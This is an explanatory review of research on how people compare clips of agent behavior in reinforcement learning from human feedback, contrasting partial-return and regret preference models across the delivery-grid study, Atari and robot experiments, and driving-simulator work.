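# Human experiments on how people compare segments of agent behavior, and how instructions change their judgments

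## How comparisons of behavior are collected and modeled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent using people's judgments of its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to write a rule that scores the agent's behavior numerically, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In a common form of RLHF, a person watches two short clips of the agent and says which is better. An algorithm infers a scoring rule that would explain many such choices, then trains the agent to score well under that rule.

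Inferring what people consider good from their choices between two clips requires an assumption about how they make those choices. In the lecture slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox called this part of the method unstudied and unvalidated. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested the usual assumption against human choices and proposed an alternative. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can learn to make choices that match an algorithm's assumption.

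### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a delivery vehicle on a map, its location), takes an action (a move to a neighboring square) and enters a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state.

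In an example task, a vehicle on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each move, +1 for collecting a coin, which then disappears, and +50 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, and the only coin is three moves away in the opposite direction. The best plan is to drive straight to the goal, for a total reward of 50 − 5 = 45. This total is the optimal state value of the starting square, meaning the expected total future reward if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. The optimal state value is 48 two moves from the goal and 42 eight moves away.

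### From choices to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure with three processes that run in parallel. First, the agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by the current learned reward function. Second, the system picks pairs of segments, which are short stretches of states and actions, and shows them to a person to compare. Third, the system refits the reward function to all the comparisons collected so far.

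"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports experiments in which agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that contractors could not compare. The method is useful because people can often recognize good behavior that they could neither demonstrate nor specify. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

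In practice nobody knows the reward function in the labeler's head, which makes it hard to say whether an algorithm has recovered it. The experiments on labelers get around this by supplying one. The researchers choose a ground-truth reward function, teach it to their subjects, and hide it from the learning algorithm. Once the algorithm has learned its own reward function from the subjects' choices, the researchers compute the best policy under the learned function and measure how much that policy earns under the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

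score = (policy's average return − random policy's average return) ÷ (best possible average return − random policy's average return)

Random behavior scores 0 and the best possible behavior scores 1. For example, if random driving averages −20 and perfect driving averages 40, a policy that averages 37 scores 0.95. A score above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

### Three models of a choice

A preference model is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. The three models in these experiments have the same form. Each reduces a segment to a single number, takes the difference between the numbers for the two segments, and feeds that difference into the logistic function:

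logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. The models differ only in which number they use to represent a segment.

For the partial-return model it is the partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within the segment:

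P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

Partial return became the standard assumption after Christiano and colleagues used this formula in 2017. Recent papers such as *PrefMoE* (2026) and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still start from this assumption, and *SP3O* (2026) says that most existing work in the field makes it.

Partial return ignores where a segment begins and ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, while the coming crash isn't counted because it happens after the clip ends, so the partial-return model ranks the first clip higher. The researchers appealed to intuition here, suspecting that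 their readers would prefer the second.

Their alternative is regret, the expected reward that a segment's actions give up compared with the best available actions. For a single step:

regret = optimal value of the state − expected return from taking the chosen action there and acting as well as possible afterward

The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. The best available action has a regret of zero and any other action has a positive regret. Since less regret is better, the order inside the formula flips:

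P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Change in expected return starts from results instead of decisions:

change in expected return = partial return + optimal value of the end state − optimal value of the start state

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(change for A − change for B)

It adds the reward the agent collected during the segment to the reward it could still obtain afterward, then subtracts what it could have expected at the start. When the environment has no chance events, this is the negative of regret. Each action then has one certain result, and each step starts in the state where the previous one ended, so the intermediate state values cancel when the steps are added up.

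If both segments start in the same state, the start value cancels too. The comparison then depends on the reward collected so far plus the most that the agent can still collect. If both segments also run to the end of the task, again without chance events, nothing is left to collect, and the regret and partial-return models give identical probabilities. The probabilities can differ when segments stop partway. This is one reason the subject is less obviously relevant to chatbots, where a labeler usually compares two single responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that such one-step decisions effectively remove the differences between the models.

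### The coin example

The vehicle in the earlier example starts five moves from the goal. In segment A it takes three moves toward the goal. In segment B it takes three moves away from the goal and picks up the coin.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Optimal value of the end state | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 8 = 42 |
| Change in expected return | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 | −2 + 42 − 45 = −5 |
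| Regret | 0 | 5 |

B's regret of 5 is easy to check by hand: three wasted moves, three more to undo them, less one coin.

The partial-return model gives A a probability of logistic(−3 − (−2)) = logistic(−1), or about 0.27. The regret model gives A a probability of logistic(5 − 0), or about 0.99. The two models therefore make opposite predictions for the same rewards and clips.

The disagreement affects what an algorithm learns. Suppose a labeler picks A, and the algorithm assumes partial return and can adjust three rewards, for a move, a coin and the goal. Both segments contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so their partial returns differ only by the coin in B. From this pair alone, the algorithm can make A the more probable choice only by giving the coin a negative reward. But the labeler likes coins and just thought this one was not worth the drive. The algorithm draws the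 wrong inference from a sensible choice because its model of how people choose is misspecified. Other comparisons in a large dataset may or may not correct the error.

Regret is harder to compute than partial return. Partial return is just a sum of rewards, but regret requires optimal state values, which change every time the algorithm revises its estimate of the reward function. In principle, the algorithm must solve the whole planning problem again after each revision. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that uses a stored set of policies, but they acknowledge that learning is still slower than with partial return and that suitable policies may be difficult to find in complex domains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count the simplicity of partial return as a reason someone might want labelers to follow it, regardless of how people compare segments by default.

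### Scoring a model against people's choices

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a preference model predicted a set of choices. The loss for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the segment the person picked. These losses are averaged over all choices, and a lower average is better. A model that only guesses, giving each segment a probability of 0.5, has a loss of about 0.69.

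If a person picks A in the coin example, the loss is 1.31 for the partial-return model and 0.007 for the regret model. If the person picks B, the losses are 0.31 and 5.01. The loss is large when a model gives a very low probability to the option the person picks, as the regret model does for B.

If seven of ten people pick A and three pick B, the regret model's average loss is about 1.51 and the partial-return model's is about 1.01. The regret model does worse than the partial-return model, and worse than guessing, which gives 0.69, although most people chose as it predicted. Its loss is high because a gap of 5 points makes its prediction nearly certain. That scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policies unchanged but makes the predicted choices more or less decisive. The researchers therefore fit a scaling factor before they compare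 losses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try a list of factors and keep the one with the lowest loss, and Knox and colleagues fit a factor on part of the data and test it on the rest. With a well-chosen factor, the regret model gives A a probability of 0.7 and its loss falls to 0.61. The partial-return model favors B for this pair, so no positive factor gets its loss below 0.69.

During learning, the algorithm takes the choices as given and adjusts the reward function to reduce the loss. To study the labelers, researchers instead hold the ground-truth reward function fixed, apart from its scale, and use the same loss to measure conformance, which is how well a group's choices fit a given model.

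Noiseless accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of human choices matched by a model that always picks the segment with the better statistic, meaning the higher partial return, the lower regret, or the higher change in expected return. For the ten people above, noiseless accuracy is 70% for regret and 30% for partial return. The measure needs no scaling factor and does not depend on the logistic function. However, it ignores how much the segments differ, so a mismatch counts the same whether their statistics are nearly equal or far apart.

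### Why luck separates regret from change in expected return

In the coin example, regret and change in expected return are the same quantity with opposite signs. This is not true for a lottery ticket that costs 2 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying 100. The ticket returns 1 on average, so buying it loses 1 in expectation, and the best decision is to keep the money.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
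|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a ticket and win | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| Buy a ticket and lose | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Regret is 1 for both buyers, because they made the same decision and had no control over the draw, but the winner has a far higher change in expected return. When the winner is compared with the person who kept the money, the probability that the winner is preferred is 0.27 under the regret model and almost exactly 1 under the change-in-expected-return model. Knox describes this as a contrast between the best decision and the best outcome. Averaged over the draw, the change in expected return from buying is −1, the negative of regret, so apart from sign the two statistics differ only because of luck.

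Partial return agrees with change in expected return here only because the prize arrives inside the segment. If the segment ends with the winner holding the ticket and the money comes a week later, the winner's partial return drops to −2. The change in expected return stays at 98, because holding a winning ticket is a state worth 100.

Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a task without chance events, where the distinction does not affect the predictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the two as separate models, though most of their own experiments also have no chance events. They see some value in both kinds of judgment. A choice by partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while a choice by regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

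### What the regret model takes for granted

The regret model assumes that people can recognize a good decision. They don't have to calculate regret, but their choices have to be consistent with it, and Knox and colleagues concede that this will hold less well when labelers have less expertise. *SP3O* similarly objects that evaluators would have to know or estimate how each action compares with the best one, an assumption that could fail in complicated environments. The partial return model requires less of labelers, who need to judge only what happened in the clip, not what could have happened or what comes next.

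Like the other two models, the regret model assumes that people choose with logistic noise. Psychologists and economists have long used this assumption, known as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Under this rule, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two segments widens. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, so their algorithm allowed a 10% chance that any given response was random.

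Finally, the model assumes that people judge decisions rather than luck, so a labeler would mark down a lottery winner for having bought the ticket. This is probably the least natural of the assumptions, and Knox and colleagues did not claim that people always behave this way. They suspected that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labeling screen could influence which they use.

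## The delivery-grid study of what people's choices follow

Knox and colleagues wanted to see which rule people follow when nobody tells them to follow one. They taught subjects a small driving game, asked them to compare clips from it, and checked which preference model better matched their answers. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same game.

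### The delivery task

A delivery van moves around a 10 by 10 grid, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Each cell has a road surface, and some cells also contain an object. Six numbers make up the ground-truth reward function:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the episode | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the episode | −50 |
| Moving on plain road | −1 |
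| Moving on brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1, added to the surface cost |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1, added to the surface cost |

Unlike the coin in the earlier example, these coins never disappear, so the van can collect the same one repeatedly. On plain road, though, a coin only cancels the cost of the move, so circling among coins earns nothing. A van that drives into a house or the edge of the map stays where it is and still pays for the surface under it. Nothing happens by chance. On the map that subjects judged, the best plan from every cell is to drive to the destination.

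The researchers wanted a game in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells, as in many real tasks. In *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, an honors thesis on the same work, Hatgis-Kessell describes this as a deliberate violation of the regret model's assumption that people can recognize a good decision. A good fit by the regret model would therefore be more impressive here than in a game where the best move is always obvious.

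### Learning the game and judging clips

The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They received $5 per session, which the researchers intended to be about $15 an hour. In the instructions, the researchers gave the numbers as dollar amounts, avoided the words "reward" and "return", and told subjects that the goal was to get the best financial outcome for the van. Between instructions, the subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. Finally, they drove two episodes on the map they were about to judge.

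Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments in random order. The screen showed two paths side by side, each normally three moves long, and subjects could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a vote for each segment and left out the "can't tell" answers. Knox's slides show a sample pair under the question "Which shows better behavior?" This wording may encourage people to judge the driver's decisions rather than the money earned.

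Only workers in the United States with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 99% could take part. After the comparisons, they took a seven-question quiz on the rules. One question asked whether running into a roadblock is ever a good choice, which it is, because a detour can be worse than the roadblock. Of the 143 subjects, 58 scored below 4.5 points out of 7, and the researchers discarded their data. They chose this cutoff from a histogram of the scores. They also discarded the data of 35 others who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. This left 50 subjects, with 1,812 choices over 1,245 different pairs.

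The exclusions removed nearly two thirds of the subjects. The sheep rule doesn't directly favor either model, since both rank a collision far below anything else that can happen in three moves. But the remaining subjects had understood the game and paid attention, and judging by regret requires more understanding than judging by partial return. So the study can't show whether confused or careless labelers would also tend to judge by regret.

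### Choosing pairs that separate the models

For many pairs of clips the two models favor the same segment, so a person's answer reveals little about which model is better. Knox and colleagues therefore chose their pairs with care. They listed every possible three-move segment on the map and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair they calculated the difference in partial return and the difference in the change in state value, where

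change in state value = optimal value of the end state − optimal value of the start state

In a game without chance events, the regret model simply adds these two differences:

regret of B − regret of A = (partial return of A − partial return of B) + (change in state value for A − change in state value for B)

The partial-return model uses only the first difference. In the earlier coin example, segment A collects 1 less than segment B, but its state value rises by 3 while B's falls by 3. The two differences are −1 and +6, which add up to the regret gap of 5. The models disagree on pairs like this, where the differences have opposite signs and the difference in state-value change is larger in magnitude.

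The researchers chose combinations of the two differences, including many for which the models make different predictions. For each combination, they sorted the pairs into four groups, by whether the segments began in the same cell and whether they ended the episode, and randomly selected up to 20 pairs from each group. Each subject judged a random selection of these pairs.

This method makes the data efficient for telling the models apart, but clips from an agent in training would contain a different mix of easy and hard comparisons. The losses below apply to these pairs, and the gap between the models could be smaller on pairs where their predictions mostly agree.

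### Holding partial return fixed

If people judge only by partial return, their answers should split in the same proportions for every pair with the same difference in partial return, wherever the segments start and end. Any remaining link between their answers and the change in state value would be evidence against the partial-return model.

Knox and colleagues looked for such a link in two sets of answers, one where the partial-return difference was −1 and one where it was −2. Only these two values had more than 30 answers and included pairs on which regret favored each side. Within each set, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, where 0 means no consistent relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the change in state value and people's choices was about 0.3 or higher, with p below 0.0001.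 People more often chose the segment that improved the van's prospects, even though the difference in money collected was constant within each set.

A correlation of 0.3 is modest, partly because an answer can take only three values (one segment, the other, or "same"), but it is strong evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain these choices. It is weaker evidence for regret in particular, because someone who looked only at where the van ended up, and ignored where it started, would often produce the same pattern.

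### How closely each model fits

To compare the models on the whole dataset, the researchers divided the choices into ten parts. They fitted each model's scaling factor on nine parts, calculated the cross-entropy loss on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The losses were 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

Raising e to the power of minus each loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the choices people made. The table includes a more flexible model with three fitted weights.

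| Model | Loss | Average probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.538 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.564 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.578 |

Regret fits people's choices better than partial return does, but neither fits closely. On average, predicting from a pair's regrets with the best scaling factor raises the probability assigned to the actual choice from 0.50 to a little over 0.56.

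No model could have come close to 1 on this data. Each "same" answer counts as half a vote for each side, which adds a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. Two people can also disagree about the same pair, and the researchers deliberately chose a game in which the best route is hard to see. The numbers are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for judging how predictable people are.

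Random clicking does not seem to explain the loose fit either. Knox and colleagues added an allowance for random answers to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but fitted its size to the data. To their surprise, the losses stayed the same to three decimal places, possibly because the quiz and the sheep rule had already removed most of the people who clicked at random.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that the choices of new subjects in their control groups, who were not trained in either rule, also tended to follow regret.

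### A model with three fitted weights

The regret model fixes how much a segment's start value, partial return and end value each count. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that leaves the weights open and estimates them from people's choices:

score of a segment = a × start value + b × partial return + c × end value

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score of A − score of B)

Both original rules are special cases of this formula. A third rule, expected return, is also a special case. It counts the money collected and the prospects at the end but ignores the prospects at the start.

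| Rule | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices, rescaled | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The fitted weights before rescaling were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. People gave the end of a segment almost the same weight as the money collected along the way, as they would under regret but not under partial return. They gave the start about half the weight it would have under regret, roughly midway between regret and expected return.

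The flexible model improved on guessing by 0.145. Regret, with its weights fixed in advance, achieved about five sixths of this improvement, and partial return achieved about half.

The lower weight on the start matters only when two segments begin in different places. Suppose that in segment A the van begins 15 moves from the destination and drives straight toward it. In segment B the van begins five moves away and goes forward, back and forward again. Each segment has three moves, all on plain road.

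| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Start value | 36 | 46 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| End value | 39 | 47 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

Partial return treats the segments as equal. Regret favors A, where the van wastes nothing. Under the fitted weights, A's score minus B's score is −0.18 × (−10) + 0.32 × (−8) = −0.76, which gives A a probability of only 0.32 of being chosen. The fitted model favors B because the van ends close to the destination, even though it wastes time. Judged by regret, this is a mistake, since the van in B also started close.

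Knox and colleagues read the weights as showing that subjects considered what was possible from a segment's starting point, but less than they considered the other two quantities. But the weights are averages over 50 people, so the same result could come from a mixture of people who fully considered the starting point and people who ignored it.

When both segments begin in the same state, the start value cancels and the fitted model is almost identical to regret on a different scale. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume a shared start in their later work, so the model does not differ from regret in this way there.

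### Why the study needed a second round of choices

The researchers also tested whether an algorithm could learn to drive well from these choices. From only the 1,437 choices in the first round of data collection, it learned a policy that scored 0.999 when it assumed that choices follow regret, and −12.7 when it assumed that they follow partial return. The best possible score is 1, and random driving scores 0.

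The cause is that, under the partial-return model, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices between segments of equal length. If the algorithm adds 2 per step, for example, each three-move segment gains 6, so the difference between any two segments' returns stays the same. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish the right reward function from the shifted one, however many such comparisons it gets.

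The shift can change the best way to drive because whole trips vary in length, even though the clips do not. With 2 added to every step, a move on plain road earns 1 instead of costing 1, and reaching the destination earns 52. A van then earns more by driving forever than by arriving. Under the true rewards, such a van pays for gas forever. To keep its losses finite, the researchers discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. Endless rewards of −1 then total −1,000, which is how a policy can score so far below random driving.

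A large shift in the other direction is just as harmful. If the algorithm subtracts 30 from the reward for every step, a plain-road move gives −31, reaching the destination gives 20 and hitting a sheep gives −80. A van one move from a sheep and five moves from the destination along plain road would lose 104 by driving to the destination but only 80 by hitting the sheep.

The regret model doesn't have this problem. Once driving around becomes profitable, heading for the destination is a mistake, which changes the regrets and therefore the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues use this contrast in a formal argument about which models allow an algorithm to recover a suitable reward function.

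The researchers collected the second round of choices solely to help the partial-return model. Some of the new pairs compared a segment that ended the episode with one that did not. Others included segments that ended early, made by removing the first one or two moves from a segment that finished the episode and adding the same number of empty steps at the end. They fixed the reward for these empty steps at zero, so a shift in reward could no longer apply to every step equally.

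Suppose one van makes two plain-road moves and then reaches the destination, while another reaches it in one move and then sits through two empty steps:

| | Three real moves | One real move, two empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 | 50 |
| With 2 added to every real move | 1 + 1 + 52 = 54 | 52 |

The shorter trip has the higher partial return under the true rewards, but the longer trip does under the shifted rewards, so a person's choice between them gives the algorithm evidence about the shift. The regret model treats the two trips as equal because neither van made a mistake.

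To confirm the explanation, the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings and kept the rest of the second round. The partial-return policy fell back to −12.7, while the regret policy stayed at 0.999. They saw a similar pattern with computer-generated choices on 100 random maps, where leaving out early endings hurt learning with partial return but not with regret. (The paper attributes 311 choices to the second round, though 1,437 and 311 add up to 64 fewer than the reported total.)

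Knox and colleagues call the remedy imperfect. It gives the algorithm knowledge that people's choices don't contain, and it assumes that people give no value to anything after an episode ends. A labeler who expects the van to go on to its next delivery might value what comes next. Earlier work dealt with the ambiguity in other ways, such as normalizing the learned rewards or making every episode the same length. These methods also build in assumptions about which behavior is best, and Knox and colleagues ask researchers to state those assumptions.

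### Learning to drive from people's choices

The researchers combined both rounds and tested how much data each model needed. They split the 1,812 choices at random into equal sets and learned a separate reward function from each set. Each reward function had six weights, one for each row of the table of rewards. They checked how often the resulting policies were near-optimal, meaning they scored above 0.9.

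| Number of sets | Choices in each set, about | Which model reached near-optimal driving | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | Regret more often | 0.076 |
| 50 | 36 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 20 | 91 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 10 | 181 | Both, in every set | 0.028 |
| 5 | 362 | Both, in every set | 0.043 |
| 2 | 906 | Both, in every set | Not tested |
| 1 | 1,812 | Both | Not tested |

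Regret's practical advantage was therefore in small datasets. With about 180 choices or more, an algorithm that assumed partial return also learned to drive well. Regret usually still scored slightly higher, losing in three of the ten sets of 181 choices, but both policies scored above 0.9. The rows all draw on the same choices from the same 50 people, so they are not independent confirmations of the result.

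The regret algorithm did this with only approximate state values. Each of its stored policies was the best for one of 70 randomly generated reward functions. The researchers removed any policy that was also the best under the true rewards, since someone working on a real problem would be unlikely to already have such a policy.

The researchers also tried the expected-return rule, because labelers might ignore where a segment starts. Learning with regret matched or beat it at every dataset size. This is a little surprising because the fitted weights fall about halfway between the two rules.

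Regret's advantage was less clear on unfamiliar maps. Knox and colleagues used the reward functions learned from people's choices to plan routes on 100 new maps with the same true rewards. The regret and partial return models performed about equally at four of the seven dataset sizes, and regret did better at the other three. With sets of about 91 and 362 choices, partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as regret. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers drew no conclusion in favor of regret from this test.

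### What the learned policies reveal about people

The driving results don't directly measure which rule people follow, because one model can learn better than the other even when both describe the choices correctly. To study this separately, the researchers generated artificial choices that followed each model exactly, then had each model learn from its own choices on 100 random maps. With 30 choices per map, learning with regret gave near-optimal driving on 83 maps and learning with partial return on 73. With 3,000 choices per map, regret reached 96 maps and partial return 91.

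The researchers then gave each model the other model's choices. Both did worse than on their own choices, and the regret model's performance fell more. If the human subjects had judged by partial return, an algorithm that assumed regret should have done poorly on their choices. It did better than the algorithm that assumed partial return, which supports the evidence from the losses that people's choices were closer to the regret model.

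Hatgis-Kessell's thesis offers a general explanation for why a wrong model can still produce good behavior, which may be why partial return worked at all on the larger human datasets. Suppose people choose by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices. The number that does this is the step's negated regret, which the algorithm then treats as a reward. The best action in any state scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so an agent that maximizes these false rewards still takes the best action every time.

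This works perfectly only when the learned values are exact. With limited data, the value of the best action in some states may be above or below zero, so the agent may again gain by continuing or by finishing too soon. In simulations with artificial regret-based choices, Hatgis-Kessell found that segments with early endings moved these values closer to zero.

The explanation probably applies better to large neural networks than to the delivery study. A reward function with six weights gives the same move on the same surface the same reward in every cell, so it can't represent regret step by step. A simpler explanation may be enough here. A policy should score well on this map if its reward function strongly rewards reaching the destination, heavily penalizes hitting sheep and slightly penalizes each move, because errors about bricks and coins would change the total by only a few dollars.

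## Human comparisons in driving and robot tasks

In the delivery study, a van moved between cells on a grid and subjects knew the reward for every move. Labelers who train simulated cars and robots usually watch continuous motion and know only a short description of the goal. Researchers have collected labelers' comparisons of this kind of motion since at least 2017, but mainly to train agents rather than to study how labelers choose.

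### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues used the two clips of a fast car near a brick wall, described earlier, as an illustration and reported no human judgments of them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the models disagree. Suppose a crash lowers the reward by 100, a scrape lowers it by 5, and nothing else affects it. The first car starts out safe, but by the end of the clip it can no longer avoid the wall. The second car starts where even the best driver would scrape the wall, and ends up safe.

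| | Car heading for the wall | Car that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Start value | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| End value | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The partial-return model puts the probability that people prefer the first car at 0.993, while the regret model puts it at almost zero.

Someone who looked only at how each clip ends would also prefer the second car, so even if every reader prefers it, this doesn't show that people judge by regret.

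The example also depends on the labeler's reward function. If that function penalizes driving fast toward a wall, the first car loses reward before it hits anything, and partial return can favor the second car too. Knox and colleagues could rule out this kind of explanation in the delivery game because they had taught subjects the rewards. Ruling it out is much harder when labelers use their own idea of good driving.

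### Progress without points in Enduro

Knox and colleagues expect the two models to differ in games such as chess, where the reward stays constant until the end. If only the result earns reward, a clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero even if a player gives away the queen. Short clips of the Atari racing game Enduro can have the same problem, because the score rises only when the player's car passes another.

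Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent on about 5,500 comparisons from contractors. They also trained agents on computer-generated comparisons that always favored the clip with more points. These comparisons were set to a tie when neither clip earned any points, which was fairly common in games with infrequent rewards. The contractors apparently did not treat such clips as equal; according to the researchers, they tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. The agent trained on the contractors' comparisons outperformed one that learned directly from the score with a standard algorithm, which struggled because random driving rarely passes other cars.

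This seems to be weak evidence against partial return. Gaining on a car improves the agent's prospects without earning points, so both regret and change in expected return would favor it over falling behind. But partial return would also favor it if the labelers' own reward function included speed or a shrinking gap. The researchers also mention the tendency in only one sentence, without a breakdown of the labels, and the result with human feedback comes from one training run.

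The tendency is more surprising given the contractors' instructions. Before labeling, contractors had to play the game for five minutes. The researchers then told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. The guidance for Enduro was to pass as many cars as possible and not get passed, and it didn't mention catching up.

The researchers also asked contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives left. This instruction is compatible with both partial return and regret, since neither gives credit for a good starting position. The models differ more on clips that begin after the agent has died. Contractors were told to treat these as average play, but the regret model would rank them alongside perfect play, because no available action could have made a difference.

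For some of the simulated robots, the researchers also told contractors how to weigh different moments in a segment against each other. When the task was to keep the tip of a robot arm close to a target, contractors were to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout over one that was near for a while and far for a while. For a four-legged robot, they were to prioritize standing upright over speed. This robot learned significantly better from human feedback than from computer-generated feedback, apparently because of that instruction. These labels therefore reflect the researchers' guidance as well as the contractors' own judgment.

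The agents' behavior doesn't show which rule the labelers followed either. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 computer-generated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function gave credit to behavior that usually comes before high reward. The computer had followed partial return exactly, so a learned reward for such behavior doesn't show that human labelers considered anything beyond the reward within each clip.

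In a second Enduro experiment, the researchers themselves made about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to stay level with other cars. OpenAI's web page about the work, *learning from human preferences*, cites this experiment to show that feedback need not match a game's normal reward. The game's score is therefore a poor guide to what a labeler is trying to reward, and a choice that contradicts the score may still follow partial return under the labeler's own reward function.

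### Driving simulators

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to compare simulated drives. Their algorithm generated pairs of continuous trajectories instead of choosing clips from a recording. The trajectories obeyed the vehicle's dynamics and took place in scenes with other moving agents. The algorithm kept a range of possible reward functions and searched for the pair whose comparison would eliminate as many of them as possible. In a simulated driving task, it reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose or generate their questions this way. The researchers then tested it in a user study.

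Knox and colleagues list this work among the studies that assume partial return. It mainly compared ways of choosing questions and took the rule behind people's answers as given.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car and 150 about a simulated robot that tosses an object. The algorithm learned weights for four driving features, and about 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. People's driving preferences were very similar, whereas their tossing preferences fell into four groups, depending on the target they wanted to hit. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a user study with the same design and clarifies that the judgment that about 70 answers were enough was qualitative.

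Sensible steering after 70 answers shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence that people judge by partial return. A wrong preference model can still produce good driving, as it did with the larger datasets in the delivery study.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) comes closer to a test of how people choose, because it checks predictions against answers that the algorithm did not learn from. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs selected by an algorithm, then 75 pairs that were the same for everyone. The researchers trained a neural network on the first 70 answers and measured how often the learned reward function predicted a driver's choices on the 75 common pairs. They hypothesized that adding features learned by the network to hand-written features would improve predictions. They did not compare regret with partial return.

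The same design could compare the two, but the choice of features would affect the result. For example, if the reward function includes the distance to the nearest car, partial return can penalize a dangerous approach before any collision. A model might then predict judgments better because its features describe good driving better, even if its assumed rule for comparing clips is wrong.

### When some moments count more than others

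Partial return adds up rewards with equal weight, and regret adds up mistakes the same way, but people may attend mostly to a few moments. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) builds a preference model around this possibility. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people evaluate experiences by moments, and an eye-tracking study in which video game players needed more time and more eye movements at important points.

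Their model calculates a score for each segment:

score = weight 1 × reward 1 + weight 2 × reward 2 + … + weight n × reward n

The difference between two scores then goes into the logistic function. A neural network learns both the rewards and the weights from people's choices. The weights add up to 1, and each can depend on the whole segment. The rewards can also depend on earlier parts of the segment, whereas the usual reward function uses only the current state and action.

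Suppose a robot walks well for three moments and then falls, earning rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −3. Another robot walks slowly and earns 0.5 at each of the four moments. If every moment has a weight of 0.25, the first robot scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.5. If the fall has a weight of 0.55 and the other three moments have 0.15 each, the first robot's score drops to −0.75, so the second robot ranks higher even though the rewards are the same.

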